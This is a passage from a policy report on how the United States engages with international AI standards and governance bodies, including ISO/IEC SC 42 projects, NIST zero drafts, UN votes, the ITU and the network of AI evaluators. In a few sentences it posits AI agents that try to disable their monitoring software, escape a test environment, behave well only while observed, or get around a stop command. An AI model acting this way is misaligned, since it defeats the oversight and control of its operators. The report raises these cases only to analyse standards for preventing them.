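Most of these dates come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) and *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), and from ISO/IEC JTC 1's history of the committee (2024). The next table shows the number of projects in each risk group.

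| Risk group | Projects | Proposed before June 2025 | Start unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Several | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Accidents | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Misuse | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 14 | 1 |

At least 14 of the 15 thus date from before the center's renaming, and most from before Trump's return to office. The exact count depends on which date is treated as a project's start. SC 42 opened the ballot on 25568 on 30 October 2024, six days before the presidential election, according to ISO/IEC (2024). *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body, gives the starting date as 12 February 2025, while a later record from ISO/IEC (2025) puts the project's entry into the preparatory stage on 21 July. By the strictest test, formal registration, 25568 and the incident project might both date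 from after June 2025, but members had proposed both before then.

The classification by risk is also debatable. The reliability project could go under "general", or human-machine teaming under accidents. But no reasonable reclassification would produce a project dedicated to loss of control, because no project's title or scope is about it.

NIST's list is also a poor guide to SC 42's agenda. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2026) lists documents on bias, explainability and the environmental effects of AI among the committee's recent publications. Yet NIST puts explainability in its lowest tier of readiness, and the White House has told NIST to remove references to climate change from its own risk framework.

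### Incident reporting

NIST has most influence over ISO/IEC 25870, because Michael Garris, a NIST scientist, edits the text. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* traces the idea to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rather than to the United States. The OECD presented a reporting framework at SC 42's spring 2025 plenary and asked the committee to turn it into an international standard, and SC 42 agreed. The original proposal, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, called such a standard "crucial and urgent" because the use of AI was growing rapidly across sectors. It also said that regulators were starting to require incident reports, so organisations needed a common framework to collect consistent data.

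The working draft specifies what a report should contain. It has 36 data elements, compared with 29 at the core of the OECD framework. The draft's elements include administrative details, the incident, the AI system, and the analysis of what happened. The largest group describes the harm. Garris aims to keep the standard compatible with the OECD framework, so organisations can keep using reports they have already filed.

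The draft defines an AI incident as an event associated with an AI system that "results or can result in harm". The scope in the original proposal covered only incidents that had occurred, but the new definition also includes some near misses. For example, if an AI agent tried and failed to switch off the software that monitors it, a company could describe the event in the standard format even though nobody was harmed. The center and two security agencies also ask organisations to pay attention to near misses in their October 2026 guidance on control incidents.

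The standard will not oblige anyone to file such a report. It does not specify which incidents to report, who should report them, to whom, or how to run a reporting system. Its importance for frontier risk will depend on laws and contracts that refer to it. Garris has compared the draft with the EU's AI Act, with SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI, and with systems for reporting software flaws, medical device failures and unsafe consumer products. If regulators adopt the format, they could more easily compare a report of a chatbot's bad medical advice with a report of an agent's escape from a test environment.

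Garris gives 19 October 2027 as the target date. When he presented, the text was still a working draft, with the committee draft and the formal ballots to come.

### Testing, generative AI and security

Red-teaming is the topic that most clearly advanced between 2024 and 2026. In July 2024 NIST said this kind of testing might need more work before standardization. By March 2026 NIST was contributing to two parts of the 42119 series on the subject.

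At least one of these parts seems to have come from Singapore. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore announced its proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, on 20 April 2026, as SC 42 opened a plenary there. The proposal builds on testing tools from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. Work had begun well before the announcement, since MLCommons, an engineering consortium, was already contributing to the text after an earlier plenary in Sydney. SC 42 created the series in October 2024 with two parts, neither specifically on red-teaming, so the red-teaming parts may have been added later, possibly after June 2025.

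A red-teaming standard can serve people with different concerns. It might specify how to choose attackers, record their attempts and report the results. One team could use it to test whether a model reveals how to culture a virus, and another to test whether a shop's chatbot can be persuaded to give refunds. Whoever orders the test would decide which dangers to test for, unless the standard lists dangers that testers must cover.

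MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks for the speed and safety of AI systems, also shows how American work can enter SC 42 without the government. In October 2024 SC 42 approved a formal liaison with MLCommons, which lets it contribute to the committee's work but not vote. MLCommons reports that parts 2 and 3 of the testing series, on testing AI systems and on verification and validation, cite its benchmarks as examples, but it does not say which ones. It wants to help define good benchmarks in part 8, and to use 42003 to show companies how to test throughout a system's life instead of only before release. It describes AILuminate, which it still calls a safety benchmark, as relevant experience.

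ISO/IEC 25568, on generative AI, could cover frontier risk more directly. ISO/IEC (2026) describes it as guidance on the sources of risk, the people who face them, and ways to analyse, treat and control the risks over a system's life. A company could use it to consider whether customers might misuse a model to plan an attack, or only whether the model might invent facts, because the scope names neither risk. The project reached the committee stage in May 2026, so national bodies have had a chance to ask for specific risks to be added, but their comments are not public. It will become a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is still developing.

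ISO/IEC 27090 is the only project on the list that is mainly about deliberate attacks. Work on it began in 2022, according to ISO27001security, a website on information security standards. For each threat, such as the theft of a trained model, the drafters planned about a page on how the attack works, what it could lead to, and how to detect and limit it. ISO and IEC published the standard on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026).

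This project fits the American emphasis on security better than any other on the list, and it predates that emphasis by about three years. It addresses a narrower danger than the center's tests for misuse. An organisation can use it to stop a thief from copying a model, but not to find out whether the model could help a terrorist.

The general projects are less obviously connected to risk. The amendment to 22989 adds terms for generative AI to the committee's basic vocabulary. ISO/IEC's draft *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) defines an "AI model" as a model used in an AI system. A rule about models may therefore leave out the filters and other software that a company puts around a model, which a rule about systems would include. NIST has faced the same problem in its own draft on documentation.

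### Recorded American objections

The two sets of 2024 resolutions give a rare view of the whole American delegation, because they record which countries objected to or abstained from each decision. The United States opposed the launch of five ballots on new projects:

- Guidance on lightweight AI systems, which run with limited computing resources. In April 2024 the United States was the only country to object.
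- A framework for describing machine learning models. The United Kingdom also objected.
- Guidance on removing identifying details from training data. The United States again objected alone.
- An assessment of the reliability of AI systems, with Australia and the United Kingdom also opposed.
- Guidance on the quality of data that generative AI produces, with Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom also opposed.

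The United States made the last four of its five objections in October 2024. All five came under Biden, and none concerns frontier risk. SC 42 asked its committee manager to open the ballots anyway. The resolutions give no reasons, and an objection at this stage doesn't necessarily mean hostility to the subject. By March 2026 NIST was contributing to the reliability project that the United States had tried to stop. The United States may have thought the proposal premature or badly drafted, then decided to improve a text it could no longer block.

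The objections also do not form a pattern against China. Three of the five proposed editors were Indian, one was Korean and one was Chinese. In April 2024 the committee unanimously backed a Chinese expert and an American, Michael Thieme, as joint editors of the project on performance measures.

Americans also did relatively little of the editing. In October 2024 SC 42 reappointed editors for 27 projects, and the only American among them, Stephen Kwan, edited two. One of his projects was on how to display information about data quality. However, Americans held the committee's chair and secretariat and led its working group on data.

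No comparable record of American objections since June 2025 is publicly known. The United States may therefore have opposed a proposal on frontier risk, or argued for stronger text on misuse, in comments that only members have seen. A single expert could also have done so without committing the delegation.

### Controllability and human oversight

SC 42 has worked on subjects close to loss of control, but under editors from outside the United States. In 2021 it agreed to ballot a project on the controllability of automated AI systems, which became ISO/IEC TS 8200. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan* (2024) lists TS 8200 among the committee's new publications. The editor of TS 8200 in October 2024 was Xiaoqi Cao of China.

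In April 2023 SC 42 agreed to ballot a second project on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, edited by Takashi Egawa of Japan. In April 2024 the committee revised the project's scope to cover "human control and monitoring of AI systems" throughout their life, and specified that it extends TS 8200. The committee recorded no American objection.

NIST does not list either project among its contributions, but its list may be only a selection, and experts from American companies may well work on them. These two projects are the ones in SC 42 most closely connected to keeping AI systems under control, and the available evidence does not show an American push for them.

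Both began before AI agents could work for hours without supervision, and "controllability" covers far more than a capable model resisting control. An operator might lose control of a warehouse robot, for example, because its emergency stop responds too slowly. To deal with frontier models, a standard would also have to consider an AI system that behaves well only while people watch it, or that finds a way around the stop command. The scope of 42105 is wide enough to include such cases but does not mention them.

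SC 42 still uses the word "safety". In April 2024 the committee split its project on functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, into three parts. Functional safety means engineering functions that protect against accidents, such as stopping a press when a sensor detects a worker's hand in the way. One question for such a project is whether an AI system can perform these functions reliably. Engineers used the term "functional safety" long before the American dispute over AI safety, and they have no reason to drop it because of a change of vocabulary in Washington.

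### The zero drafts

NIST has found a more direct way to put topics before SC 42. In March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts". These are meant to solve two problems that people in the field had raised with the agency: AI standards take too long, and many people with useful knowledge never join a committee. NIST describes four steps:

1. NIST proposes topics and asks outsiders which to choose and how to define them.
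2. It publishes an outline for each chosen topic and invites comments.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it in response to further comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new project.

Anyone can comment by email, and organisations can hold listening sessions where their members talk to NIST. This gives a small company or a university laboratory a say without the cost of years of committee meetings. The process also lets NIST submit a nearly complete text, when a normal proposal may contain only an outline, so other countries have to argue against specific wording.

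NIST proposed four topics, all of which fit the top tier of its 2024 plan. It chose the documentation of datasets and models and the testing of AI systems (TEVV). It may return to the other two if it extends the pilot: a map of the concepts and terms used to describe AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content, such as watermarks. NIST says it based its choice on the comments it received and adjusted the topics to avoid overlap with existing projects.

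The documentation draft is further along than the one on TEVV, for which NIST had published only an outline by the end of July 2026. NIST published an outline for documentation, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets*, in September 2025 and a full draft in July 2026. It accepted comments on the full draft until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). There is no sign that either text had reached SC 42 by early December.

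*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out what a developer should publish about a model or dataset. The basic model template has eight fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only the identity field is compulsory. A default profile, a more detailed version for common situations, adds many subfields and stricter rules.

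One subfield covers risks and impacts. For a model, the default profile recommends filling it in if someone has already publicly documented harm and traced it to that model or a similar one, and otherwise makes it optional. For a dataset, the same condition makes the analysis compulsory. This condition suits known problems, such as a model that produces illegal images, better than frontier risk, because the most worrying model may be the first that can do a particular kind of damage. A developer could leave out its tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons and still meet the standard.

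The draft does let anyone write a further profile for a particular industry, region or level of risk, which may add fields or make optional ones compulsory. A group concerned with frontier risk could write a profile that requires the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, without having to persuade SC 42 to require them from every developer of a small model.

Amironesei and Dunietz also limit the draft to datasets and models because they consider the practice of documenting whole AI systems less mature. This leaves out the filters that check a model's answers before a user sees them and the tools an agent can operate. Both matter greatly for frontier risk. For example, a model that can only write text is less dangerous than the same model with access to a laboratory's ordering system. In response to the outline, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, had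 asked NIST for clearer guidance on systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST kept the limit in the July draft but asked reviewers whether it could include more components without covering entire systems.

The TEVV draft will be even more general. NIST plans a framework to help organisations design tests around requirements and objectives they set themselves, and says the draft will not focus on specific methods. A company worried about cyberattacks could use it to design a sound test, but it would contain no instruction for an unwilling company to look for dangerous capabilities.

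NIST intends to submit the finished documentation draft to INCITS/AI and hopes it will become a US proposal in SC 42. Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to contribute heavily after that but to be "just one voice among many". Even so, the zero drafts are the best evidence of what NIST wants the United States to propose, because NIST chose the subjects and wrote the texts. Both drafts cover general methods of describing and testing AI without singling out a frontier risk.

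### The center and standards for agents

Some researchers had hoped that the center's predecessor would get frontier safety into international standards. Fort (2024) argued in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that such institutes were well placed to do this because they had technical experts, a mandate to work with other countries, and the standing to bring companies and researchers together.

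Fort considered three arrangements: cooperation among the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024; cooperation between the United States, perhaps with other signatories, and China; and cooperation open to all countries. Fort recommended using all three in parallel, with AI safety institutes keeping the work consistent. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) also described standards as one of the institutes' main functions, and predicted that their money and expertise would make the process faster and better.

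The American center has not visibly taken on this role. NIST's list of 15 projects comes from its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which also runs the zero drafts. The center's main effort is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it launched in February 2026. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, encourage open protocols for agents, and advance research on agent security and identity.

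A protocol is a set of rules that lets different programs exchange information. An agent that books a flight, for example, needs a way to request prices from an airline's software and show that it is acting for a particular customer. Common rules for identity and permission would help the two systems work together, and could also limit what the agent may do. Such limits might reduce some risks of hijacking or loss of control, even if the main aim of the rules was to make agents useful.

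Much of this work may never pass through SC 42. NIST says that developers sometimes create agent protocols outside formal standards bodies, and that ITL works on such protocols too. A company can publish a protocol, invite others to use it and change it within weeks. If enough developers adopt it, it may become the normal way for agents to communicate before an ISO committee approves a project on the subject.

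None of the 15 projects on NIST's list has agents in its title, and there is no known US proposal on agents in SC 42 or SC 27. According to NIST, the center was still preparing guidelines on agent security in March 2026. If the center follows the usual path from research to guidelines to standards, a US proposal on agents could still come. It would be the first in this record to start from the center's security work. How it treated agents that act against their operators without an attacker's help would show whether that concern had reached the committees.

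## What does the United States argue for in the UN, the ITU, summits and the evaluators' network?

The change in US policy is much clearer in the UN and the ITU, where American diplomats speak on their government's instructions, than in SC 42. In 2024 the United States sponsored a UN resolution on AI and founded the evaluators' network. By the end of November 2026 it had opposed four UN decisions on AI and had asked the ITU to stay out of AI governance. Most of these disputes were about which institutions should deal with AI, and American officials said much less about which risks to address.

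### Votes in the General Assembly

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. More than 120 other countries backed the text, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution connected safe AI with sustainable development and human rights, so even under Biden "safe" meant much more at the UN than protection from frontier risk.

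The table shows what the United States did then and in the five later decisions. All member states sit on the committees, which send their drafts to the full Assembly.

| Date | Decision | Result | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote | Proposed it |
| August 2025 | Creation of a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Adopted by consensus | Did not force a vote |
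| November 2025 | Military uses of AI (First Committee) | 166 to 5, 5 abstentions | Against |
| November 2025 | AI in the command of nuclear weapons (First Committee) | 115 to 8, 44 abstentions | Against |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | 117 to 2, 2 abstentions | Against |
| November 2026 | The UN's role in AI governance (Second Committee) | 79 to 57, 47 abstentions | Against |

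The American position hardened after August 2025. That month, the American delegation let through a UN text on a panel to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects and a dialogue for governments to discuss policy, although the Action Plan had criticised the UN's approach a month earlier. The delegation was willing to oppose a text alone. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

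Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, announced the harder line in a Security Council debate on AI on 24 September 2025, where he rejected "centralized control and global governance". He also described social equity, climate "catastrophism" and existential risk (the possibility that AI destroys or permanently cripples humanity) as an "ideological fixation". This account comes from *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States did not attend the launch of the UN dialogue on AI governance on 25 September, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

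Kratsios's remark is the most direct American statement about frontier risk in any of these bodies. He dismissed the worst outcome of loss of control but did not address misuse, which the center was testing for at the time. His remark also did not settle domestic policy, since three American agencies published their advice on control incidents thirteen months later.

Six weeks after the speech, the First Committee, which handles disarmament, took up two drafts on military AI. The broader one asked states to address the opportunities and dangers of AI in the military domain and called a three-day meeting for 2026. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, but *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting against this one. The delegation objected that the resolution might lead to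 "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States also voted against the second draft, which asked the nuclear powers to make sure that people, not machines, have the final say over the use of nuclear weapons.

In February 2026 the Assembly only had to appoint the panel's members, but the United States insisted on a recorded vote. Only Paraguay sided with it. The US representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

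The other speakers mostly defended the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Spain said that AI creates an interdependence no state can govern alone. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the European Union and others, including Australia, Canada and South Korea, all of which work with the United States in the evaluators' network. China asked the panel to make capacity-building its core issue, and Britain asked the members to publish their working procedures, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

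The American objection does not fit the panel well, because the panel regulates nobody. It reviews existing research once a year, and its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies in the first report because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The United States gave a better argument when it explained the November vote, saying that a harmless first step can lead to binding rules later. That is a reason to oppose almost any UN work on AI, whatever risk it addresses.

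### The Geneva dialogue and the vote of November 2026

The dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. One of the four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", the phrase American diplomats brought to the General Assembly in 2024.

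China's ambassador, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. He defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026). The European Union called for an independent scientific baseline to avoid a race to the bottom "whereby technological advances are pursued at any cost", according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* from its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

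Frontier risk was on the agenda in Geneva, mainly because of the panel. Its first report found that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. But a delegation that wanted to focus on such dangers would have had to persuade other governments as well as the American one. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers collected beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

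Unlike in the earlier votes, most of America's allies sided with it on 25 November 2026. Russia had drafted a text for the Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, affirming the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. None of the recorded objections concerned frontier risk. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The European Union said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its own objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway and Switzerland also voted against the draft, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

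### "Super intelligence" at the ITU

The ITU's highest body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years and can amend the ITU's underlying treaty. It met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The United States had filed its main position in March, in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). It opposed any change to the ITU's constitution and convention, arguing that they were already clear and flexible enough.

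A later American proposal concerned Resolution 214, the ITU's mandate for work on AI. The conference of 2022 had adopted that resolution after proposals from the United States and Canada jointly and from European governments. According to the consultant Anthony Rutkowski, in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the United States now wanted three changes:

- replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout;
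- delete references to shared concerns about the technology;
- prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics.

Regional groups, Australia, and China with India and Vietnam made five other, more modest proposals on the resolution. Rutkowski evidently wants to keep the resolution, so an American delegate might give a different summary.

This is the clearest case of the new vocabulary reaching an international negotiation. Trump's order of 29 September bound only the executive branch, but within five weeks American officials were asking all of the ITU's 194 member states to adopt its term. The request to stop work on governance matters more than the change of term. In its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, the ITU groups its AI activities under three headings, one of which is standards and policy. The American text would have left the technical standards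 work unchanged and cut back the policy work. It did not name misuse or loss of control, but by ruling out governance work in general it would have kept the ITU from taking up the governance of either.

Whether the proposal passed is not public. The ITU has restricted the conference's provisional Final Acts to authorised users. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's closing announcement lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the priorities for the next four years. That is consistent with either the adoption or the defeat of the American amendment, because the United States had not objected to technical standards.

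### The G7, the OECD and the G20

The United States has been easier to work with in smaller groups. G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026 and adopted nine declarations. One on protecting children online included commitments on safety by design, chatbots that adapt their language to a child's age, and joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The United States was able to join this declaration despite its turn away from the term "AI safety", though the declaration addresses a wider social harm rather than a frontier risk.

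The other AI discussions at Évian dealt with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The G7's document on frontier risk is its 2023 code of conduct, which came out of the Hiroshima Process. Officials updated the system companies use to report their compliance in May 2026, around a meeting of G7 digital ministers. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts a month later did not mention the process. The work had therefore survived at a technical level but lost prominence among the leaders. It is not known which government wanted the process left out.

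The American positions at the OECD and the G20 that are easiest to document date from before 2025. In 2019, Trump's first administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles and welcomed the G20's "human-centered" AI principles, and in 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. CSIS uses these steps to argue that the second Trump administration has broken with the first as well as with Biden. If so, Republican policy in general does not explain the new attitude to international bodies.

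### The India summit and the Pax Silica declaration

India hosted the fourth summit in the Bletchley series, called the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used it to promote the scientific panel that the United States had just voted against. The day before the declaration came out, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that there was "huge consensus" on it and that he hoped for more than 80 signatories, according to Common Dreams. It is unclear whether the United States signed. An American signature would mark a change from Paris, where the United States refused to sign, but it would indicate a position on frontier risks only if the declaration mentioned one.

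A few days earlier, the center had said that in New Delhi it would keep advocating for "U.S. interests" and for approaches to evaluation that reflect "gold-standard measurement science".

Washington's alternative to these summits is Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths that the State Department launched in December 2025. At its second summit, on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and rejected a global governance framework. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He also criticised "digital sovereignty", by which he meant a country's attempt to build every layer of the technology itself, and proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Jia, who was competing with Helberg for the same customers,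 used the same phrase in Geneva eleven days later to mean the freedom to buy from whomever one likes.

Thirty-four other countries signed the American statement. Meanwhile, China was building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July.

### The evaluators' network before 2025

The network of government testing bodies is the only international group where American officials have kept working on measuring advanced AI. Its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, prioritized the risks of synthetic content, the testing of foundation models, and risk assessment for advanced systems. In a joint mission statement, the ten members promised "a common technical understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations", according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024).

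Governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on problems with synthetic content, such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without consent.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint testing trial on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make false statements about a text it had just been given. None of these is a dangerous capability. The testers wanted to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get comparable results, and they learned that small differences in method could change the scores.

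The joint statement on risk assessment came closest to addressing frontier risk. It built on the warnings in the Bletchley declaration and on later commitments by governments and companies. The members agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. An institute could apply these six procedural criteria to a study of nerve agents or biased hiring software, and the summary of the statement does not say which dangers to assess first.

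### The new name and the papers on evaluation

The members met again in early December 2025 in San Diego, where CAISI hosted them alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

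In February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus, which Britain's AI Security Institute sets out in AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what a test is for before they design it;
- describe their methods so that others can repeat the work;
- choose between measuring a model at its best and measuring it in ordinary use;
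- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- report each test separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- give estimates of uncertainty;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members left five questions open. One that bears directly on frontier risk is whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm in the real world. If an AI model can find flaws in the software of water pumps, for example, a risk model would cover who might use that ability, what access they would still need, and how many people might lose their water. Those in favour argued that this ties a test to a concrete scenario. Others noted that some evaluations, such as a comparison on public benchmarks, do not measure risk.

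That is a fair point about benchmarks. But the same ten members had made risk assessment one of their three priorities fifteen months earlier, and an evaluator could now follow their whole list of good practice without considering any danger.

The network finished its first full guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, who neither build the model nor work for the government. It covers the choice of objectives and benchmarks, the conditions for comparing results, record-keeping, and elicitation, which means trying to get a model's best performance. Without careful elicitation, a test may miss dangerous capabilities.

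AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises papers that three members published on the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, starting with identifying the relevant risks. France's recommended that evaluators with little money first ask what decision their results could change. The Canadian institute argued for openness about aims and methods, but made an exception for test questions on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber dangers, which could help an attacker. Misuse still concerned some members, even if the common guidance did not centre on it.

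| Topic | November 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Common understanding of AI safety risks and mitigations | Science of measuring and evaluating advanced AI |
| Synthetic content | A priority, with research funding | Absent from the published lists |
| Risk assessment | A priority, with a joint statement | Use of risk models left open |
| Test methods | A priority, with a joint trial | The main subject, with a guidance document |
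| Languages and cultures | Part of the joint trial | A point of consensus |
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Not among the joint priorities | An exception to openness in Canada's paper |
| AI agents | Not among the joint priorities | Next subject for guidance |

The network therefore reduced its work on synthetic content and risk assessment and expanded its work on agents. The first change matches the June 2025 cut to the center's own tasks.

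American influence on the new papers is unusually easy to see. AISI names NIST's AI 800-2, the draft on automated benchmark tests, as the most notable publication the guidance builds on. The center had already said in February that the consensus reflected many of its own efforts. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains the center's membership in the Action Plan's language about innovation, American values and authoritarian influence. The agreed text, by contrast, reads like the work of people who run tests, and it is hard to find anything peculiarly American in its advice to report uncertainty.

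### Who wanted the new name?

No public document identifies who proposed dropping "safety" from the network's name. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, based on a draft document that contained the word "re-focus". The British government used the same word the next day.

There is a reasonable circumstantial case that the United States initiated the network's change of name. It had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months before, it hosted the meeting, and NIST often uses the words "measurement" and "science". After Lutnick's statement, an American official could hardly have kept promoting an international network of "AI Safety Institutes".

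But Britain had dropped the word "safety" first, in February 2025, and it gained the coordinator's role when the network's name changed. It may have wanted a name that matched its own institute's, or it may have offered the change to keep the Americans in. Canada and Singapore still called their own bodies AI safety institutes in the summer of 2026, so they weren't embarrassed by the word, but they accepted its removal from the network's name. The most likely explanation, though it is a guess, is that the British and Americans both preferred the new name and nobody else cared enough to resist.

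### Talks with China

China is not a member of the evaluators' network or Pax Silica, and in the UN it has supported most of what the United States opposed. But in the autumn of 2026, the two governments began discussing AI with each other, using language that American delegates had avoided elsewhere.

After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary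 Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that promise, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

Bessent's version is close to what the United States had voted against a year earlier, when the First Committee asked nuclear powers to keep people in ultimate control of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi had already affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024. This suggests that the United States objected to the UN as a forum more than to the principle. A bilateral promise also binds the rival whose conduct worries Washington most, and gives no third country a say in American policy.

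"Human control" can mean two things, and the officials did not separate them. In Bessent's sense, a person takes part in a decision to use force. An army can satisfy this by having an officer approve each target, even if the officer has no time to check the machine's recommendation. The Chinese phrase could also cover loss of control, where an officer's approval gives no protection because the system has disabled the officer's controls. If the two governments meant loss of control, they took up a danger close to the one Kratsios had mocked in the Security Council, but three spoken or summarised phrases are too little evidence to establish that they did.

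Misuse might have been an easier subject. R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, discussed shared concerns about cyber and biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva*, an interview from the summer of 2026. The official announcements, as reported, mention neither risk, although an incident channel could carry news of an AI-assisted cyberattack.

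### Routes into the standards bodies

Of these positions, only the one on Resolution 214 is known to have gone directly to an organisation that writes technical standards, and the United States asked that organisation to do less. There is no sign that the Pax Silica declaration, the G7's texts or the talks with China have led to a proposal in ISO or IEC. They could hardly have done so yet, because the term "guardrails" is too vague for a drafting group to work from.

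The administration may also not want to take this route. CSIS describes a strategy of setting standards in practice by selling American technology abroad, so that buyers adopt the standards along with the chips and models. Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports has this aim. If the administration expects this strategy to work, it has less reason to spend years seeking votes in Geneva.

Others are working on AI evaluation in the meantime. At the ITU's AI for Good summit in July 2026, a workshop discussed an ITU standards group's benchmarking work, and a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool methods and resources for evaluating foundation models. If the ITU develops its own standards for testing advanced AI, Chinese experts may have written more of the drafts than American experts.

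The evaluators' network has the most suitable material on the Western side for SC 42, which is developing a series of standards for testing AI, including a part on benchmarking and red-teaming. NIST's draft on benchmark tests has already become the basis of guidance for ten members of the network, and the same experts could submit the text to SC 42. No such submission is known, and it would mostly contain advice on method.

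The incident channel with China may need a standard sooner. Two governments that promise to warn each other must first agree on what counts as an incident and what a warning should contain. SC 42 is already writing a common format for incident reports. The format's editor is American, and China has a vote on it.

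## What does a security framing cover, and what does it leave out?

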